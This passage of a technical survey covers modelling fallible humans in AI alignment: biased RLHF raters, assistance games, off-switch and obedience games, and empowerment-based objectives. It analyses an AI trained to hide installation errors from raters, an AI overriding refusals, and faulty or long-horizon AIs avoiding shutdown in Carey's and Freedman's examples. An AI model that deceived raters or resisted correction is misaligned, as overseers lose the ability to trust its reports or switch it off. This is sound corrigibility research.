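| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than 1 when biased ratings outnumbered correct ones by three to one, as the formula predicts. Basing β on whether the question tends to trigger a bias also failed, because every reply to a question then gets the same β and the biased majority still determines the result. In a test of this method on the smaller collection, 9.4% of answers were correct, compared with 54.6% when β depended on the reply itself.

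Random guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so 82.7% is a real success, but 53.5% mostly means that training did not make the model much worse than chance. In the main test on the smaller collection, the model scored 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% after training with a fixed β. Its lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions.

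The benefit depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. In the larger collection, the judge was another version of Mistral-7B. It correctly identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time, after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct it where it systematically chose the wrong answer. For the 21 biases it judged with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by more than 80 percentage points over training with β = 1. For the four it judged with less than 55% accuracy, the improvement was at most 1 point.

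The experiment used no human raters, and the trained model only had to answer A or B. So it shows that a judge can correct the effect of artificial ratings on a small model when there is an agreed correct answer, but not that it would improve a chatbot that writes essays or gives advice. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer. They defend overruling people on errors that psychologists have studied for decades. Overruling is harder to defend when a rater prefers the longer answer, because the judge would have to know whether the rater wanted more detail.

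### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also give misleading feedback because they don't see everything the AI does. Lang and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but assume that the rater sees only a record of the AI's actions. The rater judges the record by the average value of what might have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is. Standard RLHF then assigns that average to whatever the AI actually did.

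In one of their examples, an AI installs software and the rater reads the log. The AI can run the installation normally or hide any error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 units, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because it is harder to repair. Not trying to install the software is worth 0, but it leaves an empty log, just as a hidden failure does.

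| What the AI does | True average value | Value learned if the rater suspects a hidden failure 10% of the time | Value learned if the rater suspects one 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

If the rater is trusting, RLHF trains the AI to hide errors. With these numbers, honesty would get a higher reward only if the rater attributed more than 80% of empty logs to a hidden failure.

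Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which the same events always produce the same record. They compare a policy that is best according to RLHF with one that is truly best. Unless one of them is best by both standards, the RLHF policy must go wrong in at least one of two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, it leads raters to overestimate its results more than they would those of the truly best policy. In *overjustification*, it leads raters to underestimate its results less, while making the actual results worse. Lang's post illustrates overjustification with a child who vacuums whichever room the parents are in, so that they notice the work but also have to put up with the noise.

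The value that RLHF assigns to a policy equals its true value, plus the average amount by which raters overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. RLHF can therefore favour a worse policy over a better one only if raters overestimate the worse policy more or underestimate it less. This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone. Lang notes that when answers are simply true or false, the average overestimation is the proportion of all answers that are false but that the rater accepts as true.

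The theorem applies to a system of any size, so developers of commercial chatbots face this incentive whenever raters cannot see everything that matters. The theorem does not establish how large the effect is, and the paper's tests use only two toy installation tasks with simulated raters. These raters are assumed to know that they see only part of what happened and to calculate averages correctly, so real raters may do worse.

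Building the rater's beliefs into the human model can help. In four test cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that knew exactly what the rater believed found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The version failed in the fourth case because the comparisons lacked some information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI was set to hide errors, so the comparisons determine only the average value of those two outcomes. A reward function that gives an enormous value to a successful installation with error hiding on can therefore fit the ratings as well as the true one. Where the comparisons do determine the values, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the values.

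### Asking raters better questions

Developers can also change what they ask people. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot arm that learns to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. A teacher demonstrating the movement may keep the cup well away from the laptop but pay less attention to its distance from the person. The robot uses the demonstrations to detect which features the teacher neglected, discards what it had inferred about those features, and asks the teacher to compare pairs of movements that differ in them. It can also tell the teacher what to focus on.

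The human model gives each feature its own β for each question, but without an explanation, β is the same for all features. When the robot asks the teacher to attend only to the distance from the person, it sets β to zero for everything else. In simulations without explanations, targeting the neglected features improved the robot's results over standard questioning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

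In a study with twelve people, targeting and explanations each improved the results, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Participants also found the questions easier to answer with an explanation. But the researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the study did not test whether the robot could reliably detect this itself. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first but later made the results worse, because a person who looks at one feature in isolation reveals nothing about how to weigh it against the others. One participant in the study was unsure how much priority to give the feature, and another preferred to balance all of them.

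A developer could try the same approach with long answers by asking raters to judge only correctness and setting β to zero for length. This assumes that raters can ignore length when told to. Suppose the instruction only halves the effect of length in the earlier example, and a rater compares a correct answer of 100 words with a wrong one of 400. The rater will then prefer the correct answer 56% of the time, and a reward model fitted with β at zero will estimate the value of correctness as 0.25, when its true value is 1.

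## Assisting a fallible person whose goals are uncertain

People who rate a chatbot's answers judge its work without taking part in it. In an assistance game, the person is a second player in the same world as the AI, and an action scores well only if it serves what that person wants. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive, because fooling the person does not raise the score. This is true within the game, where the rules determine the score, but a deployed assistant cannot look up the score and has to rely on its model of the person.

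### How the game works

The reward that the person and the AI share at each step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the two actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. In the definition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give, the AI does not know θ, but both players know how likely each possible θ was at the start. Together they try to maximise the expected total

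J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γᵗ·R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)]

where π_H and π_R are their policies and γᵗ is the weight on a reward t steps ahead.

Watching, asking and deferring can each raise the total, although the rules do not prescribe them. Suppose the gym assistant could move the member to an off-peak plan. The change is worth +1 to the member with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, so making it without asking is worth 0.4 on average. If the assistant asks first and the member always answers correctly, the assistant never makes a bad change and the average rises to 0.7. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the member's lost time and annoyance amount to less than 0.3.

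The AI's best action also depends on the person's policy, π_H. Suppose asking a question reduces the payoff by 0.1 and the member can undo a bad change without loss. If the member always notices bad changes, the assistant should make the change and let them correct it, which is worth 0.7, compared with 0.6 for asking. If they never read their statements, it should ask, because acting first is worth only 0.4. The two options are equally good if the member notices two out of three bad changes.

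In principle, one could solve for the person's and the AI's policies together, but the person's best strategy then depends on what the AI currently believes, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, and few people keep track of that. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn near-optimal policies over repeated rounds, but the person then needs a learning algorithm too. Most practical work instead fixes a human policy and computes the AI's best response to it, so any error in the assumed policy carries over into the AI's behaviour.

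### When to leave the decision to the person

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the AI thinks the plan could turn out good or bad.

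Now suppose the member judges the off-peak plan wrongly with probability ε. A good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth

0.7·(1 − ε) − 0.3·ε = 0.7 − ε

Acting at once is still worth 0.4, so the assistant should defer only if the person's error rate ε is below 0.3, which is also the chance that the assistant's own best guess is wrong. When a good plan would help as much as a bad one would hurt, whoever makes fewer mistakes should decide. For a Boltzmann chooser, an ε of 0.3 corresponds to a β of about 0.85.

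| True ε | ε the assistant assumes | What it does | Average result | Best available | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Defers | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 5% | 35% | Acts | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0% | Defers | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A wrong estimate of ε does harm only if the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of 0.3. As long as the member is right more than half the time, the loss from misplaced distrust can reach 0.3, while the loss from misplaced trust is at most 0.2. Misplaced trust becomes the more harmful mistake when something misleads the member so badly that they are usually wrong.

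The threshold also moves with the assistant's confidence. If it were 95% sure the plan was good, it should defer only to a member who errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI with no doubt about what the person wants has reason to wait only if the person never errs. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

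For people who choose by the Boltzmann formula, and an AI whose belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting over the next best option:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction)

U is the plan's value, π(U) is the probability that the person lets it proceed, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the plan gets better. P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is what the AI gains because the person's decision carries information. The second is what it would lose if the switch were triggered at random. The plans below show the effect of uncertainty in a simplified case. Each has an average value of 0.4 and two equally likely possible values, and the member has a β of 1.

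| What the plan may be worth | Acting at once | Waiting for the member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for certain | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 or −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1.4 or −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 2.4 or −1.6 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI made as uncertain as possible is less useful. In their simulations, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the AI had more actions to choose from. They also note that the switch is the AI's only source of information in their game. With other sources, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

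### Orders from someone who makes mistakes

In the off-switch game, the AI commits to the person's answer. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the AI hears the order first and then decides whether to follow it. The person gives an order every round, and the AI estimates their wishes from all the orders so far. If the person ever errs, an AI with a correct model does better than one that always obeys, because over time it learns the person's wishes and follows only the orders that serve those wishes. The more error-prone the person, the more there is to gain in the end, but the longer the AI takes to learn.

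These gains depend on the model, and a wrong β can make the assistant override a refusal it would otherwise obey. Suppose the assistant starts 70% sure that the off-peak plan is good, and the member says no. If it assumes a β of 1, its confidence in the plan drops to 46% and it obeys. If it assumes a β of 0.5, it gives the refusal less weight, its confidence drops only to 59%, and it changes the plan anyway.

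Milli and colleagues show that an assistant can avoid this with a cruder method, *maximum likelihood*, which ignores the assistant's starting belief and picks the wishes that make the person's orders most likely. At any positive β, a refusal is more likely if the plan is bad, so the assistant obeys no matter which positive value it assumes. More generally, a wrong β only rescales the estimated wishes, as it does with raters' scores, so the method is safe for a person who actually follows the Boltzmann formula.

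Leaving something the person cares about out of the model does more damage. Suppose three gyms cost €20, €30 and €40 a month and are 10, 20 and 30 minutes away, and the person asks for the middle one because their friends go there. If the assistant's model contains only price and travel time, with a fixed weight per euro and per minute, no choice of weights makes the middle gym the single best option. The assistant will treat the request as a mistake and book one of the other two.

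In simulations with ten options per round, an AI that lacked relevant features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An AI with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first, but eventually gained the full benefit of acting on its own judgement. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a test in which the AI obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks how many it would have followed if each had been its only evidence. A maximum-likelihood AI with the right features should find that it would have followed nearly all of them. An AI that finds otherwise is probably missing features and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test recovered some of the reward lost to missing features and did not reduce reward when no features were missing.

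### Carey's counterexamples and the replies

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens to the off switch when the AI's code contains a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) In his example, an AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 but −50 if θ is 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which would make the AI score the risky option at 54 when θ is 1.

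The faulty AI may understand the person correctly. If they order the safe option, it infers that θ is probably 1, which makes the risky option look even better. Because the AI scores that option at least 2 under either value of θ, no order or shutdown request can change its decision. The fault and the bad value of θ coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even the best human strategy yields about −1 on average.

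An off switch that works whatever the AI calculates would solve this. The person orders the safe option and presses the switch if the AI heads for the risky one anyway. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty AI can avoid the situations in which the switch works, it will. Carey considers rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. A reward equal to what it would expect from carrying on works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the AI slightly better off.

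He also shows how the test that Milli and colleagues propose can miss a fault. Suppose the gym assistant's software records "pause the membership" and "cancel the membership" as the same action, and always cancels when it carries that action out. Its predictions are perfect while it observes the member pausing their membership every summer, but when it takes over, it cancels the membership.

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 post, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave test other assumptions of the off-switch game. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction, including being switched off. In one of their examples, the game lasts 100 rounds and the AI has two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. In a single-round game the AI would have no reason to refuse, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on and propose the second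 action. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", removes the conflict. Long plans are a harder problem because people judge them less reliably, which gives the AI more reason to overrule them. Breaking plans into small steps makes each judgement easier, but the AI then has to ask for approval much more often, such as each time a robot picks up a mug.

Two comments under the post reply to Carey's argument. In one, one of the post's authors observes that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that as far as they know the researchers behind assistance games never claimed to have solved Carey's cases. This is fair to the original theorem, which assumes correct probabilities, but it does not answer Carey's practical point that people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong. Another commenter argues that human irrationality causes little trouble as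 long as the AI knows exactly what form it takes, and that the real danger is a wrong model. The off-switch calculation supports this, since an assistant that knows ε is 0.4 acts on its own judgment and loses nothing by it, although it no longer takes the member's orders.

Other work seeks guarantees that depend less on the AI being uncertain about the person's goals. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game AI shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows everything the person has observed. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference and keeping the off switch within reach strictly above doing the task well, so the AI defers even when it is sure of the goal. This gives up the benefit of overruling someone who is mistaken. Carey prefers a small shutdown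 module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty.

### An assistant for building houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems with fewer than 20 goals. The Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, because each goal is a complete house plan on a grid of 1,100 cells. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

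With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might gain by stopping the player from building. Their method, AssistanceZero, which plans from separate predictions of the goal and the player's next action, did much better. With a simulated player that copied human actions, it built 27% of the house. The pair finished 80% of the house with 158 actions by the player, compared with 71% and 200 actions when the player worked alone.

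For the final comparison, the researchers used the human model that combines copying with planning.

| Assistant | Player's actions | Share of the house it built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked that when a player corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others of the same kind.

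This is good evidence that assistance games can work with many possible goals and real people, but weaker evidence about misspecification, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses (though the assistant hadn't seen them), a mistake affected only a block or two, and nobody tried to switch the assistant off. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots the same way, with a language model simulating the user. That would bring in the language model's assumptions about people, which Liu and colleagues found overestimate how rational people are.

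### Suggestions that are hard to check

A player can see at a glance that a wall is too high, but a large change to a computer program is much harder to check. Zhu and colleagues built an assistant that plans around this difficulty. It keeps a joint probability distribution over what the user wants, how hard they find large changes to check, and how decisively they respond. Before each suggestion, it works out what it would learn from a yes or a no, and what it would suggest next in each case.

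In the main test, a simulated user wants to reach the end of one of four branches, and the assistant has five suggestions to get them there. When large changes were hard to check, the assistant succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. An assistant that also learned how hard the user found checking, but planned only one suggestion ahead, succeeded in 21.5%, and one that ignored the difficulty never succeeded. An assistant given full information about the user succeeded in 99%.

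A second test had only two suggestions and two possible goals. The best opening was a modest suggestion whose main use was to reveal which goal the user preferred. The assistant succeeded in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.5% for one that planned equally far ahead without accounting for what it would learn along the way. In both tests, the simulated users followed exactly the formula the assistant uses to model people, so the results cannot show how well it would work with people who reject suggestions for other reasons.

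### Keeping several human models at once

Zhu and colleagues' assistant applies a more general remedy. If designers do not know which model of the human is right, they can give the AI several, with a probability for each. A co-author of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* prefers this kind of approach to trying to perfect a single model.

The off-switch example shows the benefit. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the member errs 5% or 35% of the time. Its next decision depends only on the average, 20%, so it asks. Asking avoids the loss of 0.25 that came from assuming 35% if the true rate is 5%, and loses only 0.05 if the true rate is 35%. The assistant can also improve with experience, provided it later finds out which of the member's decisions were mistakes. It could not identify the mistakes from the decisions alone, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give.

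The remedy fails if none of the models is close to the truth. Suppose the assistant considers error rates of 5%, 20% and 35%, all equally likely at first, and assumes that errors occur at random. In fact, the member misjudges only 2.5% of short contracts but 90% of long ones, because the small print misleads them. If one contract in five is long, they make 20 mistakes in 100 decisions. The assistant then assigns a 99.6% probability to the 20% error rate and keeps deferring. On long contracts, deferring is worth −0.2 on average, whereas acting on its own judgement would be worth 0.4.

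A longer list of models helps if it happens to include one in which errors depend on the length of the contract. Carey objects that no system can reason about every possible world and set of values, so designers have to leave most possibilities out, and the dangerous ones may be among them. An AI could instead hand control back whenever all its models predict badly, similar to a test that Milli and colleagues propose. That check would not trigger here, because the 20% model predicts the total number of mistakes exactly. For the check to work, someone would have to think of counting the long contracts separately.

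## Human power as an objective that takes account of people's limits

An AI in an assistance game has to work out what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham leave this step out, on the working hypothesis that an AI can be both safe and useful without it. A gym assistant built this way would try to keep the member able to exercise, to rest on the sofa, or to do anything else their time and money allowed.

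### Empowerment as channel capacity

The idea of helping people without knowing their goals is older than this proposal. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined *empowerment*, which treats the world as a communication channel. A person's actions are the message that goes in, and the later state of the world is the message that comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information the actions could carry:

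empowerment = the maximum of MI(actions; later states) over all ways of acting

MI stands for *mutual information*, the number of bits someone learns about the actions by seeing the later state. Two buttons that always have different effects give a person 1 bit of empowerment, and four such buttons give 2 bits. If each of two buttons has the other's effect 10% of the time, empowerment drops to 0.53 bits. If both always have the same effect, empowerment is zero.

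In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. An AI that maximises a person's empowerment has reason to unlock doors, repair tools and stay out of the way, because each of these gives the person's actions more effect.

Channel capacity is hard to compute in large environments, so later researchers used substitutes. In 2020, Du and colleagues measured how much the final states vary when a person acts at random. In 2024, Myers and colleagues trained a neural network whose representations of situations let an assistant estimate empowerment. Another common substitute, *effective empowerment*, is the mutual information calculated from how a person actually acts, without searching for the maximum.

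*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that complete text such as computer code. The assistant writes the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, then stops. Predictable text involves little choice, so the person loses little by handing it over and can concentrate on the design decisions. The assistant doesn't need to infer what the program is for.

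### What empowerment leaves out

Empowerment counts every difference a person can make, including differences nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act in. The AI can connect the person's controls either to the goals or to seven switches unrelated to those goals.

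With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each of three steps, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, they can attain one of four goals at one of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 possible histories and 3.7 bits. An AI that maximises empowerment therefore connects the switches and makes every goal unattainable.

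Empowerment also doesn't measure whether an action has the effect the person intended. Suppose someone swaps the wires behind the gym assistant's "pause" and "cancel" buttons without the member knowing. The buttons still have two distinct effects, so empowerment is still 1 bit, but the member gets the wrong result every time.

The formula also leaves out human error. It takes the maximum over all ways of acting, and the way that reaches the maximum is usually close to random, because varied actions carry more information, but nobody who wants something acts like that. A list of 1,000 gym plans gives the member about 10 bits of empowerment even if they could never find the right plan in it.

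The original measure also concerns one person at a time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to bystanders. The researchers trained assistants to increase one simulated user's effective empowerment in small grid worlds, where the assistant could move boxes that blocked people's paths. A second simulated person shared the space and pursued their own goals. The paper compares this bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

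The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. Even with the same layout, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The simulated people did not adapt to the assistant, and the study measured their loss in empowerment, which ignores people's goals. Still, the mechanism does not depend on special assumptions. For example, a gym assistant that books every free evening slot for its own member takes those slots from everyone else.

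### From goals to bits of power

Heitzig and Potham start from goals and count how many a person could attain. For each person and each possible goal g, they define a capability C, which depends on the current state s:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal holds in s
- C(s, g) = 0 if everything ends in s and the goal does not hold
- C(s, g) = γ_h·E[C(s′, g)] in all other cases

E[C(s′, g)] is the average capability in the next state. It depends on how the human model predicts this person would act if they wanted g, on how other people would act, and on what the AI does. The patience factor γ_h is slightly below 1, so a goal counts for less the longer it takes. If the member would need ten weekly steps to get fit and succeed 60% of the time, their capability at γ_h = 0.99 is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.6 = 0.54. The 60% already accounts for evenings when they would be too tired to go.

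The formula follows partly from axioms. Capability may depend only on the probabilities of what happens. It must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and 1 only when the goal already holds. It must also be possible to calculate today's capability from tomorrow's. Many formulas satisfy these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

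They then combine all of a person's capabilities into individual power, measured in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals. The axioms behind this step pin the formula down more tightly:

- The names of the goals make no difference, and a higher capability for any goal means more power.
- Adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
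- Delaying all goals equally does not change which of two situations gives more power.
- If two areas of life do not affect each other, the power a person has in each adds up.

Together they leave only the value of ζ open, which must be greater than 1. This parameter expresses a preference for reliability, as comparing ζ = 2 with ζ = 1 shows.

| What the person can do | Capabilities | Power at ζ = 1 | Power at ζ = 2 |
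|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two certain outcomes | 1, 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same, but picks the wrong one 10% of the time | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.85 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Watch one coin toss | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 bits | −1 bit |

Choosing between two coin tosses gives as much power as choosing between two certain outcomes at ζ = 1, but only as much as having a single certain outcome at ζ = 2. The preference for reliability can also favor giving a person fewer achievable goals. At ζ = 2, one certain goal counts for slightly more than two goals with a 70% chance each, since 1² is more than 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98.

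Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric: a person who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits, and a person who can only watch as one is picked at random has −log₂ k. This argument fits poorly with another of their conditions, *coverage*, which requires every state to count as attaining at least one goal. Coverage adds a capability of 1 for the present state, so power can never be negative. Including that goal in the table would raise every figure without changing the order within a column.

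### Which goals count

The list of possible goals also affects the result. Suppose the gym assistant considers only two goals, getting fit by the summer and saving enough for a trip. The last column shows what happens if the designer replaces "a trip" with "a trip to Rome" and "a trip to Lisbon", each with the same chance as before.

| Plan | Chance of getting fit | Chance of a trip | Sum of squares | Sum if two trips count |
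|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the membership | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Keep it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Keep it and send reminders | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.14 |

The assistant keeps the membership and sends reminders when the list has one trip, but cancels the membership when the list has two, although nothing about the member or the gym has changed. Reminders matter in both columns because the human model predicts that someone who wants to be fit would go more often if reminded. An assistant that assumed perfect rationality would see no use for them.

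Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that counting some goals in many variations, or including very broad ones, can distort the measure. They hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals, which would not require data about any particular person. They also describe a version that treats every possible state of the world as a goal, so it needs no separate list. This makes the calculation easier, but the result still depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention another manuscript on how an AI with this kind of objective could manipulate the choice of its own goal list.

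A designer could also weight the goals by how likely the person is to have them and update the weights from the person's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham suggest this as a middle way between their approach and assistance games. It would bring back the problem of inferring goals from behaviour, but only gradually if the AI learned slowly, because most goals would stay in the sum.

Power and empowerment often rise and fall together. If a perfectly rational person makes a single choice, ζ = 1 and every outcome counts as a goal, individual power is at least as large as empowerment. In the example of two buttons that go wrong 10% of the time, power is 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits. This relation fails once the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower power but don't change empowerment.

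Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high power guarantees a certain minimum of empowerment if no two goals can both be met and none is already met at the start. High empowerment does not guarantee any power, as the switches example shows. They also ranked 50 situations by both measures in each of 1,000 randomly generated environments. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The measures often disagreed even though the test left out the main reasons for them to differ, since every outcome was a possible goal and the simulated people never erred.

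### Several people

To combine the power of everyone affected, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I_h)

where I_h is the power of person h and the sum runs over all people. It does not matter who has which amount of power, and moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P. Another axiom states that adding someone with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, which keeps the measure focused on people who have little. The parameter ξ sets the strength of the aversion to inequality. At ξ = 1, two people give the following results.

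| First person | Second person | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 bits | 10 bits | just below 0 |

The last two rows show how the formula protects a person's last binary choice. If two people each start with 1 bit and one loses theirs, no gain for the other can make up for the loss. At ξ = 2, even unlimited gains for three other people would not be enough. An AI with this objective would take account of the bystanders in Yang and colleagues' grid worlds. It would also divide a resource equally if each unit gave the same number of bits to whoever received it.

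The protection is very strong in large groups. At ξ = 1, one person with 0 bits contributes 1 to the sum, while a million people with 20 bits each together contribute only 0.95. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may look extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. Every additional person with finite power also lowers P, which is 3 for one person with 3 bits but 2 for two such people. Their model keeps the set of people fixed, so the AI cannot gain by changing who counts, but they expect questions of population ethics to arise in large applications.

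### Time, uncertainty and soft maximisation

The AI cares about power at all later times as well as now. Long-term power L at time t is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t)·2^(−η·P_u))^ρ]

P_u is the combined power of everyone at time u, and the sum runs over all times from t onwards. The factor γ_r gives less weight to the distant future, η represents an aversion to uneven power over time, and ρ represents an aversion to uncertainty. E is the average over possible futures.

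The formula penalises variation over time much as the previous one penalises inequality between people. With η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, two periods with P = 2 give L = 1, while one with P = 1 and one with P = 3 give L = 0.68. The formula also penalises uncertainty. For a single period, P = 2 for certain gives L = 2, but a coin toss between P = 1 and P = 3 gives L = 1.68. The axioms require neither penalty, and they also allow formulas that are neutral about variation or reward it. Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious forms because of the incentives these create.

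The AI then picks actions by soft maximisation:

P(a) ∝ 2^(β_r·Q_r(a))

Q_r(a) is the AI's estimate of long-term power after action a, measured in bits and with the same aversion to uncertainty. At β_r = 5, an action that is 1 bit better than another is 32 times as likely, so with two actions the AI takes the worse one about 3% of the time. If the difference is 0.1 bits, it does so 41% of the time. A low β_r therefore protects against errors in the AI's estimates, but it also makes the AI more often take actions that it estimates to be worse.

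Heitzig and Potham also mention a more restrained use of the measure. The AI would serve a particular person, for example through an assistance game, but would avoid actions expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. This might suit a household assistant better, since its owner probably does not expect it to weigh everyone's interests equally.

None of these steps tests whether the human model is right. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham take that model as given and keep their mixture of habit and deliberation only as an example in an appendix. Every capability depends on the model, and their axioms guarantee that its predictions are combined sensibly, but not that they are accurate. The examples that follow use very simple models of human error.

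### How many options to offer

Suppose the AI can decide how many options k a person gets, and each option attains a different goal for certain. The person chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The option they want is worth 1 to them and every other option is worth 0, so they pick the right one with probability

p = e^β_h / (e^β_h + k − 1)

There are k goals, each with capability p, so the person's power is

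I = log₂(k·p^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ·log₂ e^β_h − ζ·log₂(e^β_h + k − 1)

Adding options raises the first term and lowers the total through the last. The two effects balance where their rates of change are equal:

1/k = ζ / (e^β_h + k − 1)

Multiplying out gives e^β_h + k − 1 = ζk, and therefore

k = (e^β_h − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Since k must be a whole number, the best menu is one of the two nearest sizes.

| β_h | ζ | Best number of options | Chance of picking the intended one |
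|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 19 | 53% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 83% |

An AI that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, with β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, 19 options give a person 2.4 bits, while 1,000 options give −1.4 bits, less than a single option would. This supports their claim that the AI they propose would not overwhelm people.

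Even with their preferred value, ζ = 2, the assistant offers many options, and the chance that the person picks the intended one approaches one half as β_h grows. A gym assistant would offer 19 plans to a member whom it expects to choose the wrong one 47% of the time. Designers who find this unacceptable would need a higher ζ. At ζ = 5, the assistant offers five plans and expects the member to choose correctly five times in six.

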